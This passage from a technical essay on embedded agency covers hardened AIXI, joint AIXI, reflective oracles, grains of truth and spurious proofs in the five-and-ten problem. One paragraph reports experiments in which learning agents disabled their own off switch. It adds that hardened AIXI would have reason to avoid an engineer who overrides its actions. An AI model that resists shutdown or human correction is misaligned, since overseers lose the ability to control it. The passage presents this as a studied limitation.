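When the hardened robot first crashes in the radioactive room, its log records "turn", but its recomputed history contains "straight", followed by −30. This rules out programs in which going straight always gives 10. The remaining programs must allow "straight" to end in the debris. If the robot comes to believe this happens half the time, it values the short route at −10 and takes the safe one, which gives 6. Choosing "turn" on purpose would not help, because the radiation would flip that choice half the time too.

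Whether the robot learns to avoid the room depends on how likely a crash is. If a crash follows "straight" with probability *p*, the short route is worth 10 − 40*p*, which is more than 6 as long as *p* is below 10%. If the radiation were weak enough to keep *p* below that threshold, the robot would be right to keep using the short route, and it would do so once it had a good estimate of the risk.

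Hardened AIXI can also cope with interference that is perfectly regular. If something always swaps left and right, it learns to compute "left" when it wants to go right. (Self-reflective AIXI, a later agent that predicts its own actions, instead selects the action that it wants its body to perform.)

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar check for a different purpose. They study environments that simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do in situations it may never face. Their "reality check" modifies an agent so that it first verifies that it would have taken every action in its history. If it finds one it would not have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. This changes nothing in an ordinary environment, where all the actions in the agent's history are its own. But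 one flipped bit in the radioactive room would leave such a robot repeating its first action forever, whereas hardened AIXI replaces the foreign action and continues.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI under interference does exactly as well as ordinary AIXI would if the interference were part of the environment. Let μ be the environment and let the function *f* describe the interference. When the agent computes an action *a*, *f* gives the probability that it performs some action *a*′ instead. This probability may also depend on earlier percepts and performed actions.

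We can treat *f* as part of the agent or as part of the world. In the second case there is a new environment, μ with the subscript *f*, which takes the computed action, passes it through *f*, gives the result to μ and returns μ's percept:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) := \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\, a_i,\, e_{<i}).$$

Here $e_{1:t}$ stands for the first *t* percepts, $e_{<i}$ for those before step *i*, and the double bar separates the percepts from the actions the environment receives as input. Write $\pi_{\text{off}}$ for hardened AIXI, $f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}$ for hardened AIXI with its actions corrupted by *f*, and a policy as a superscript for the probabilities of histories when that policy acts. The theorem is that, for every series of percepts,

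$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\, e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}\, e_{1:t}).$$

The left side is the probability that hardened AIXI receives these percepts while *f* corrupts its actions, whatever actions it ends up performing. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives the same percepts in the new environment, where nothing can change its choices. Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two agents also have the same expected total reward.

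The short proof starts from the fact that, once the percepts are fixed, hardened AIXI computes the same actions whatever its body has done. The probability of a history is therefore μ's probability for the percepts multiplied, at each step, by *f*'s probability of turning the computed action into the performed one. Summing this over all the actions the body might have performed gives the definition of the new environment.

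The result holds for any deterministic policy, not just AIXI's, whether or not the policy is intelligent. But it requires that the agent always recomputes its past correctly. This condition is met if radiation flips the stored action, but not if it damages the stored percepts or the calculation itself. The function *f* also depends on which action the agent computes, not how. If long calculations overheat the machine and corrupt its actions, *f* cannot represent the fact that a shorter calculation leading to the same action would have been safer.

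Wyeth interprets the theorem as showing that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any computable interference. (If *f* were not computable, the new environment might lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class, and AIXI might never learn to predict it.) Here "optimally" can only mean as well as AIXI would do in the new environment. AIXI can make an irreversible mistake there before it has learned anything, so hardened AIXI can too, for example if the robot doesn't survive its first crash.

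The theorem also applies equally to harmful interference and to a human who overrides the robot for good reasons. In Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the learning algorithms that avoided the whisky also disabled their own off switch, because they treated both as obstacles to collecting rewards. Hardened AIXI would have the same reason to avoid an engineer who kept changing its actions and lowering its reward.

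### An agent that can see itself act

Hardened AIXI ignores its record of what it did, but its percepts may contain the same information. The robot may see its wheels turn, or its designers may feed the log back to it as an observation. Suppose that the percepts always show which actions the agent performed, as if it were watching itself in a mirror. Only one series of performed actions is then consistent with a given series of percepts, so the sum on the left of the theorem reduces to a single term. If im⁻¹ is the function that reads the performed actions off the percepts, the corollary is

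$$\mu^{f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}}(\text{im}^{-1}(e_{1:t})\, e_{1:t}) = (\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}\, e_{1:t}).$$

The agent behaves like ordinary AIXI in a world that sometimes visibly alters its actions. Seeing the altered actions gives it more to learn from than a poor reward does. The robot in the radioactive room sees its wheels turn to the side when it has computed "straight". It could then expect the room to interfere with its gripper as well, which it could not easily infer from the crashes alone.

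Wyeth thinks people may be more like hardened AIXI than like the usual version. We perceive our own actions when we see our hands move and hear ourselves speak, but the "true" action is harder to identify. It might be the conscious decision before the movement, though he notes that psychologists have predicted such decisions before people knew they had made them. Perhaps we remember only how our actions looked and felt, and reconstruct the choices afterwards. He admits that this argument is far from rigorous.

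### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth has proved the theorem and its corollary. He expects that hardened AIXI would also leave the anvil alone, but his argument for this is informal.

In this argument, before the agent has any powerful means of acting on the world, engineers give it data about its surroundings and interfere with its hardware in ways that do no lasting harm, such as running a weak current through one of its chips. Each time, the agent sees its body do something other than what it computed. Because the interference follows the laws of physics, the agent gives more weight to possible environments that describe in physical terms both the outside world and how its actions get altered. Such an environment predicts that dropping an anvil on itself would interfere with its actions permanently, and possibly leave it with no reward ever again. The agent therefore has a strong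 reason not to drop the anvil once the engineers release it.

Xia proposed this supervised tampering in Bensinger's dialogue, where most of Rob's objections were to artificial punishments. The repair matters when the engineers interfere with the agent's choices. Ordinary AIXI can learn from a magnet that slows its arm, but it would attribute the effects of an electrode that alters its choices to its incompetent friend.

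The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the agent's actions are tampered with before its release. If they are first corrupted when the anvil lands, the agent learns too late to avoid the damage, and the theorem does not apply.

The second is that a very good approximation of AIXI is already running on the hardware. The agent has to recompute its past choices reliably and find the physical explanation among an enormous number of others. A weak approximation might do neither. Wyeth says his argument is solid only for a very good approximation.

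The third is that physics makes the generalisation simple. The agent has to predict a violent, permanent disturbance after seeing a few brief, mild ones. If it already has an accurate description of how electricity and metal behave, applying that description to its own chips may take fewer bits than making an exception for anvils. This is plausible, but nobody has calculated how many bits each would take, and the theorem does not show that the agent would consider a lasting loss likely enough to be deterred.

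AIXI does not need an accurate description of its own hardware to learn how damage changes its actions. It cannot have one, because a world containing AIXI lies outside its hypothesis class, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also notes. But the function *f* receives the computed action as input, so without reproducing AIXI's reasoning, it can describe when that action will fail to reach the body.

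A more serious rival is the hypothesis from *AIXI and Existential Despair* that physics alone determines what the body does and the agent only observes. Wyeth replies that the actions of such complicated hardware would be very hard to predict with certainty from physics, whereas the recomputed action matches what the body does whenever the hardware works properly. Programs that use the computed actions should therefore predict better in normal operation, and physical explanations should predict better during tampering, so the agent would believe that it controls its body exactly when it does.

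This reply is convincing for exact AIXI, but some program could in principle perfectly predict the actions of a computable approximation. Wyeth assumes, without proof, that such a program is too hard to find or too long to matter.

### What hardened AIXI still cannot learn

Wyeth does not claim that the repair solves every problem of embedded agency. Even after the tampering, hardened AIXI cannot literally believe that its choices depend on its hardware. It treats the choices as coming from outside the world and learns only that physical events can stop them from taking effect. He also leaves open whether an approximation would mistake its earlier, poorer choices for corrupted ones and seek more computing power as a result.

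Hardened AIXI can learn that it is part of the world only when something affects its performance. Seeing that computers exist may not be enough to make it consider the idea, though a person might consider it after seeing a brain in a jar. Wyeth is not certain that hardened AIXI has this limitation, and he can't think of a case where it would do harm in practice.

The agent also seems unable to reason anthropically, which means using its own existence or location as evidence about the world. If a factory has built either one copy of the robot or a thousand, hardened AIXI has no natural way to reason about which copy it is. Wyeth does not know whether this is a practical problem or only a philosophical one.

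## Including the agent among its own hypotheses

Hardened AIXI learns that events in the world can change its actions, but it still treats its choices as coming from outside it. A more direct fix is to make AIXI's hypotheses predict its actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth was once convinced that this solved the problem, but he now thinks that on its own it makes a worse theory of intelligence. It works much better if the agent and its hypotheses share a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

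### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter analysed the direct repair under the name "joint AIXI". They treat the history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and apply the Solomonoff prior to all of it. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI adds it to the history and uses the prior to predict the next percept. Otherwise it plans as AIXI does, assuming it will take the best action at every later step.

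Joint AIXI learns from its own choices because its hypotheses, unlike AIXI's, predict them. Each action shifts weight towards the hypotheses that gave it a higher probability. Suppose the delivery robot thinks its computer is as likely to be damaged as healthy. A healthy computer would choose the stairs 10% of the time and a damaged one 50% of the time. If the robot takes the stairs, joint AIXI raises the probability of damage from 50% to 83%. AIXI would learn nothing about the computer from the choice itself.

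Joint AIXI also makes this update when it is merely considering the stairs, because it evaluates an action by adding it to the history. Its reasoning is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world as well as a cause of what happens next.

However, joint AIXI loses realizability. Its choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce, so no hypothesis generates the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Earlier researchers usually assumed that such an agent would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter knew of no proof. Since they could guarantee nothing useful about the agent's actions, they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks those actions.

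### A world that copies the action

Their test case is a very simple environment in which the agent has two buttons, 0 and 1, and its reward is the number on the button it presses. A person would see the pattern within a few presses. AIXI would too, because some short program copies the action into the reward, and that program never loses weight because its predictions are always right.

Joint AIXI may never become sure of the pattern. Wyeth and Hutter apply a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about sequences in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. For some of these sequences, the Solomonoff prior's probability for the repeated bit keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount, however long the sequence runs. An adversary can construct such a sequence by choosing the bits that aren't repeats in response to the predictor's predictions.

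These shortfalls multiply. If the probability is 0.9 at each bad step, then after 200 bad steps joint AIXI has given the rewards it received a total probability of less than one in a billion. For AIXI, a copying program of 20 bits would keep the corresponding total at about one in a million or more, however long the run. Joint AIXI can therefore end up arbitrarily far behind AIXI as a predictor of the same rewards. (Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI can also end up arbitrarily far behind joint AIXI on other histories.)

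Solomonoff's normalisation, which rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, partly fixes this. Wyeth and Hutter show that with normalisation, as long as the percepts continue, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, no matter who chooses the actions.

Normalisation can only help if the missing probability was in the gap and not on the wrong reward. The two results together therefore show that, even in the worst case, joint AIXI eventually gives almost no weight to the wrong reward but keeps giving weight to the possibility that no percept will follow. If we read gaps as a chance of death, the adversary can repeatedly make joint AIXI expect that a harmless button might kill it. Normalisation removes this false expectation, but it also removes any correct expectation that the percepts will end.

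The repair has other limits. The theorem does not establish how fast the predictions improve, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

They also leave open whether joint AIXI would choose such unfavourable actions itself. This looks unlikely in the copying world. No program can produce the adversary's sequence, so it contains infinitely many presses of button 0, each of which gives up a reward of 1. An agent that settled on button 1 would produce endless 1s, which the Solomonoff prior predicts very well. But in a richer world, the best actions might follow a pattern that no program can produce. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to treat actions as input.

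### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's problem is that it is more powerful than any of its hypotheses. The hypotheses can be made more powerful by giving them an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever halts. But an agent that weighs up hypotheses with a halting oracle needs a stronger oracle itself, so it is still more powerful than they are. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same gap reappears with every deterministic oracle.

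Players of games face a similar regress. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails, but the first can predict this and will choose tails too. No pair of choices is consistent, because the losing player would have predicted the other's choice and switched. If each program tries to predict the other by simulating it, neither ever finishes.

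Fallenstein and colleagues resolve this with an oracle that answers some questions at random. A program calls the oracle *O* with another program *M* and a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. The question is whether *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. *M* may toss coins, and it may also call *O*. For a program that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle is reflective if it follows these rules:

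- If the probability is greater than *p*, *O* answers 1, meaning yes.
- If the probability is less than *p*, *O* answers 0, meaning no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, *O* may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

With such an oracle, a program can find another program's output probabilities without running it. If *M* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, calls with the thresholds 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 return 0, 1 and 0. Each call halves the range in which the probability can lie, so after ten calls the range is less than 0.001 wide.

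### A program that outputs the opposite

The third rule prevents a paradox. Suppose *M* queries the oracle about itself with threshold 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. (A standard theorem allows a program to obtain its own source code.) If the oracle answers 1 with probability *x*, *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *x*.

If *x* is greater than 1/2, *M* outputs 1 less than half the time. The second rule then requires the oracle always to answer 0, so *x* would be 0, which is a contradiction. If *x* is less than 1/2, *M* outputs 1 more than half the time, and the first rule requires *x* to be 1, which is also a contradiction. If *x* is exactly 1/2, *M* outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows the oracle to answer at random. A 50:50 answer is therefore the only consistent one.

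The oracle's odds depend on the threshold *M* uses. If it were 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that *M* would output 1 with probability 0.3.

Suppose a different program outputs the same answer as the oracle instead of the opposite. If the oracle always answers 1, the program always outputs 1, so the answer is right. Always answering 0 is also right, and so is answering 0 or 1 with equal probability. The rules allow all three, so they do not determine a single oracle.

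### Why a reflective oracle exists

The oracle must consistently answer every call about every program, even though the programs may depend on one another in endless loops. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists.

The proof uses infinite tables of probabilities. For every possible call, a table lists the probability that the oracle answers 1. For every program, including every state a program can reach partway through a run, it lists the probability that the program eventually outputs 1. The proof gives a procedure for updating any such table.

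A program's new entry depends on the next step in its run. If the program tosses a coin, its new entry is the average of the entries for the two states that can follow. If it calls the oracle, the new entry is also an average, weighted by the table's probabilities for the two answers. If it halts, the new entry is its output. The new entry for a call is 1 if the program's entry is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If they are equal, the new entry can be any number from 0 to 1.

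A table that can stay the same after an update describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a table exists, provided the allowed entries never jump across a gap. They never do, because any number is allowed in a tie. For the program that outputs the opposite, the allowed answer switches between 0 and 1 as the program's entry passes 1/2. If the procedure didn't allow every number in between when the entry is exactly 1/2, it would rule out the only consistent answer, 1/2.

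### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) starts from the observation that a real agent cannot be more powerful than the world that contains it. It replaces the ordinary programs in the hypothesis class with programs that can call a reflective oracle, and the agent uses the same oracle.

This does not simply move the problem up a level, because the agent can compare its options by calling the oracle. Suppose action 0 brings $20 and action 1 brings $15, and the agent values these at 0.20 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a coin-tossing program that outputs 1 with probability

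$$\frac{1 + 0.15 - 0.20}{2} = 0.475$$

and calls the oracle about this program with the threshold 1/2. Since 0.475 is less than 1/2, the oracle answers 0, and the agent takes action 0. If the two actions were equally good, the oracle could answer at random, and either action would be fine. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best so far with each remaining one in turn.

With one call to the oracle, a program can therefore make the comparison that keeps ordinary AIXI out of its own hypothesis class. The reflective agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so they can include a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter call this approach "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)". Because the agent's learning problem becomes realizable, they see no reason to treat its actions as if an adversary had chosen them.

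Wyeth adds that, with a reflective oracle, it matters little whether an agent predicts its actions and percepts together or keeps separate beliefs about its own behaviour and the world. The probabilities from the two methods differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore approximately learn that it is part of its world, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that it is not.

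The oracle also has to handle programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.3 and 0 for thresholds above 0.5, but it can switch from 1 to 0 at any point between them. The agent treats the switching point as the probability of a 1, so its predictions are complete even when a program might never finish.

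This changes how the agent can represent its death. In AIXI, the laboratory program that searches forever for a crushed camera stops producing percepts. In reflective AIXI, the oracle supplies the next percept, and the definition allows it to supply full rewards as well as zeros. Whether a program that gets stuck leads the agent to expect any harm therefore depends on the oracle. The hypothesis class still contains programs that explicitly predict zero reward forever after the anvil falls.

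### An oracle that a program can approximate

The original proof that reflective oracles exist does not show how to find one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program's answers can eventually settle on the oracle's.

The method lists all possible calls and builds the oracle in stages. At the stage covering the first three calls, a table gives each call a probability in steps of one eighth. Each call has nine possible probabilities, so there are 729 possible tables. A program can check a table in finite time by running the programs named in the calls for three steps and seeing whether their outputs already contradict it. At the next stage, it extends the table to a fourth call, uses steps of one sixteenth, and runs the programs for one more step. Since a complete reflective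 oracle exists, at least one series of tables can be extended forever without a contradiction, and the search converges to such an oracle.

Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle cannot be used to determine whether any given program halts. The randomness in its answers removes just enough information to prevent this, which is why a limit-computable reflective oracle is possible.

As a result, a program can approximate reflective AIXI in the limit. Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do this for the original infinite-horizon AIXI, so the agent that can include itself among its hypotheses is, by this measure, easier to compute.

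### A grain of truth

Reflective oracles also solved an old problem in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game and update their beliefs rationally will end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem requires every player to have given a positive probability, called a grain of truth, to the strategies that the others actually use. But the others choose those strategies as best responses to their own beliefs, so the strategies may be too complicated for anyone to have considered.

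Small collections of strategies can meet the condition. Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each thinks the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same type, so both players have a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the collection.

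Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a much larger collection. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the collection itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the collection also contains any modification of these best responses that a program with the oracle can carry out. An agent of this type can therefore consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, including versions of itself with the left and right actions swapped.

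Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They supply what was missing, a strategy that belongs to the collection and gives every other strategy in it at least some fixed share of its probability. A player can use this strategy to predict an opponent it knows nothing about.

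The construction is a program that uses its own description. To calculate its next prediction, it divides by the probability it has assigned to the history so far. It gets this probability by querying the oracle about itself, so it never has to simulate itself.

Wyeth and colleagues then prove two kinds of convergence. If the players know which game they are repeating and all respond optimally to such beliefs, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, players who care mainly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise. The randomness comes from the oracle, which has to answer at random when both choices are equally good.

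If the players do not know the game, optimal planning is not enough, because it may explore too little. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, which makes the agent explore. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then tends to 1, even if the players start out unaware that there are other players.

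These results show that an agent can learn about a world that contains other agents as capable as itself, but they do not make the agent safe. A Thompson sampler under an anvil may well pick a hypothesis in which releasing the anvil yields high reward, and a grain of truth in its prior does not help once the anvil has destroyed it.

Earlier theorems had suggested that no large collection could work. John Nachbar's results assume that for every randomised strategy in the collection, there is also a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. Some strategies in the reflective collection have no such counterpart. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that convergence fails if one adds a small random number to the players' rewards. In Matching Pennies, the two choices then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational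 players don't randomise, and each can exploit the other once it learns to predict the other's choices.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that such arbitrary changes are impossible in their setting because the collection is countable. They add that, by filling gaps in a certain way, the oracle can shift the players' expectations until the two choices are exactly equal in value. The reply is sound, but it depends on an infinitely precise balance, which no physical machine would achieve.

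### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum returns to the kind of sequence that joint AIXI fails on, in which a rule determines only some of the bits. Kusum proves that a Solomonoff predictor with a reflective oracle learns such rules without the extra normalisation step.

The main theorem concerns rules that set a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1. A rule may set both limits to 1 at some points, which means that the next bit must be 1, and to 0 and 1 at others, which allows anything. The limits must be computable, but the process that produces the bits need not be. Let *d*ₜ be the distance between the prediction at step *t* and the range that the rule allows. If the process obeys the rule, then

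$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2\right] \le (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the limits and *C* is a constant that does not depend on the rule. Since the total is finite, the distances must tend to zero with probability 1. If *K* + *C* is 100 bits, for example, the predictor should miss the allowed range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times in its entire existence.

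The proof relies on the predictor belonging to its own hypothesis class. Kusum constructs a rival hypothesis that uses the predictor's own forecasts but moves any forecast outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. A program with the oracle can compute the predictor's forecasts, so the rival is also in the class. No hypothesis in the class can beat the predictor by more than a fixed number of bits, but the rival would do so if the predictor's forecasts fell outside the range too often. The argument fails for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor because its forecasts are too hard for its own hypotheses to compute, so the rival is not among them.

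In the copying world, the reflective predictor therefore becomes certain that the reward will match the action, even if an adversary chooses every action. It also learns rules that involve chance, such as a button that pays out 70% of the time. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane asked whether the normalised version of the ordinary predictor can learn such rules, and the question is still open. An appendix extends the result to statements about the next *m* bits, for any fixed *m*.

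Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, in a slightly weighted sense. If it keeps making predictions between 60% and 70%, the proportion that come true ends up in or close to that range. Suppose an adversary sees each forecast and then outputs the bit that the predictor considers less likely. Forecasts above 60% would always be wrong, so by the theorem, the predictor can make only finitely many of them. Its forecasts have to approach 50:50, much like the oracle's answer to the program that outputs the opposite. The reflective predictor therefore avoids the bad calibration that Demski and Garrabrant warned of in agents whose hypothesis class lacks the true environment.

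A final theorem concerns whether a program can compute every hypothesis in the class from a predictor's forecasts. The class contains everything a program can compute from the forecasts, but it may also contain hypotheses that can't be computed from them. Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute the whole class, by storing the probabilities of every hypothesis in the forecasts for histories made up of some number of 1s followed by the first 0. A probability *q* is stored as the forecast 1/3 + *q*/3, so 0.6 becomes about 0.53, and multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1 recovers it. Any actual sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the change affects at most one of the predictor's forecasts and barely worsens its predictions.

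One could say that this predictor's forecasts contain a complete description of the predictor and all its rivals, but Kusum added that description as a codebook, and reading it requires forecasts for histories that never happen. It is unknown whether the original reflective predictor has the same property.

Like the older convergence results, these theorems cover only forecasts along the history that actually occurs, not forecasts of what would follow an action the agent has never taken, such as releasing an anvil.

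### Whose oracle?

The rules allow many reflective oracles, so someone has to choose one. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. With one oracle, therefore, both drivers keep left, with another both keep right, and with a third both choose at random. If one driver uses the first oracle and the other uses the second, they crash, even though each confidently expects to pass safely.

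Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical but hard to justify for players in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more reasonable for one agent that models only itself, because the agent and its self-model can use the same oracle by design. Wyeth and colleagues expect their convergence results to hold even if the real world never calls an oracle, as long as the world is in the agent's hypothesis class.

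The choice of oracle also affects what an agent can learn. Every reflective oracle gives the agent all the computable hypotheses, but for any probability distribution, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle makes it computable. Wyeth and colleagues do not know which non-computable hypotheses are available with every reflective oracle. Wyeth suggests that agents playing against copies of themselves should use an oracle chosen to favour cooperation, but he has not yet studied this.

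### Unlimited computation

Reflective AIXI can be as powerful as its environment only because both have unlimited computation. Wyeth and Hutter consider this its main limitation, and a serious one. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no reason to build a faster version of itself, so it is unclear what the theory implies about agents that improve themselves. Wyeth also sees a risk of constructing a "theory of nothing", because an agent like AIXI would never need a calculator or scratch paper, and any agent in a world with limited computation must itself be limited.

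One could instead study what happens as real agents get more and more computing power, though Wyeth warns that the result may depend on whether the agent's power grows faster than that of its surroundings. The limit-computable oracle does not settle this, because when a program approximates it, there is never a way to tell whether the current answers are final. A robot deciding now whether to enter a radioactive room could be relying on an answer that the program will later reverse.

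The oracle is also outside physics. A hypothesis can describe the agent's computer in full detail, but in the theory nothing can damage the oracle or make it overheat. In the Heating Up game, reflective AIXI still could not represent the heat from its own oracle calls.

### Being in the world and knowing where

Reflective AIXI's hypotheses can contain an exact copy of reflective AIXI, but the agent does not learn from this that the copy is itself. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano assume that an agent choosing an action already has a version of the world program with the agent's output replaced by that action. For a robot, this means simulating the world with a different signal coming out of its decision-making component. Whoever writes that program has to know which component makes the robot's decisions.

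Suppose two identical cabinets stand by the loading bay, each containing a computer that runs reflective AIXI and controls its own robot. A hypothesis can describe both computers perfectly. It takes the agent's action as input and places it on the wire from the left cabinet, and it uses the oracle to calculate the right-hand robot's action. The agent can therefore predict exactly how its twin will behave, which ordinary AIXI could not do. But as in ordinary AIXI, the hypothesis does not have to treat the left computer as the source of the action on the left wire. Kosoy and Appel try to supply this missing connection with a theory that works out where the universe runs the agent's code.

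The oracle makes the difficulty raised in *AIXI and Existential Despair* worse. Exact AIXI could not come to believe that physics alone determines what its body does, because no program could simulate a computer running it. A program with a reflective oracle can simulate a computer running reflective AIXI, except for the outcomes of the agent's random choices. The agent can therefore give a high probability to a hypothesis that perfectly models its own decision and in which the action it is considering has no effect.

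## Choosing an action while predicting one's own behaviour

An agent can have a reason to choose one action over another even if none of its hypotheses takes its action as an input. It can treat each action as evidence about which world it is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this for deterministic worlds, where the starting state determines everything the agent will do. When the agent supposes that it takes a certain action, it rules out every world in which it does something else. It then picks the action for which the remaining worlds are most rewarding.

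This works only if the agent considers every action possible. A standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so if it knows its own source code, it should also know what it is about to do. To value its other options, it then has to divide zero by zero, as described earlier. Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent with imperfect logic may have the same problem, and they illustrate this with a choice that any person would find easy.

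### Five dollars or ten

An agent whose only goal is money can take a $5 note or a $10 note. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs that can refer to each other's code. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent program spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

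One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. But if the search is long enough, the agent takes the 5. The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. With □*P* standing for "*P* is provable", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P.$$

In words, if a proof system can prove that *P* would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove *P*.

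Let *P* be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose that *P* has a proof within the agent's reach. The agent's search succeeds, and because 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the 5.
2. The world pays out 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
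4. Therefore, if *P* is provable, it is true. The agent's proof system can follow the first three steps, so it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no false step. Since the agent never takes the 10, "if it takes the 10, it gets 10" and "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" are both true, but the agent acts on the second. More reasoning leads to a worse choice here, because an agent with too little time to find the proof would have taken the 10.

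Demski and Garrabrant admit that the agent's rule is slightly contrived, because it requires a proof only for taking the 5. They also consider an agent that searches for any proof of what its two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. In the simple world described here, it takes the 10, since the direct proof is very short. But suppose the world program is rewritten to pay out the same amounts through a long, convoluted calculation. A direct proof now has to work through that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

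AIXI would take the 10 because it treats the two actions as possible inputs to a program and has no beliefs about which one it will choose. People who describe the problem also treat the actions as inputs, since they can imagine putting a different agent in the same situation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the world into an agent and a hole where the agent fits, which is most of what solving the problem requires. An agent inside the world cannot observe where that division lies.

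People sometimes make absurd predictions about actions they will not take. Someone who is sure of taking the $10 might think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." This is harmless because it concerns the worse option. The formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the better option, so it avoids that option and never tests the false prediction.

### Probabilities close to zero

Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little uncertainty about an agent's own behaviour makes the division possible but does not make the result sensible. They are responding to the objection that no real agent is completely certain of what it will do, because its hardware might fail. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits.

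Suppose an agent can take a left path worth 5 or a right path worth 10 if it is healthy and 0 if it is damaged, because a damaged agent would fall into a ditch. The agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will go right because of damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will go right while healthy. If it goes right, the chance that it is healthy is therefore only 1 in 11, so it values the right path at about 0.9 and goes left. Its prediction that it would go left was correct, and it will make the same choice tomorrow.

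Multiplying both small probabilities by ten would change nothing, because only their ratio matters. The agent would go right only if it thought a healthy trip to the right was more likely than a damaged one.

Wyeth notes that an agent using a version of the Solomonoff prior with a reflective oracle never divides by zero when it conditions on an action, because it gives every finite history some probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this property a "grain of uncertainty" and observes that it is easy to obtain by including one hypothesis in which all actions and percepts are random. But if the agent goes right only under that hypothesis, it will expect random noise on the right-hand path, whatever is really there. Wyeth leaves open what happens when an agent reads its own source code and the probabilities of the actions it won't take fall very close to zero.

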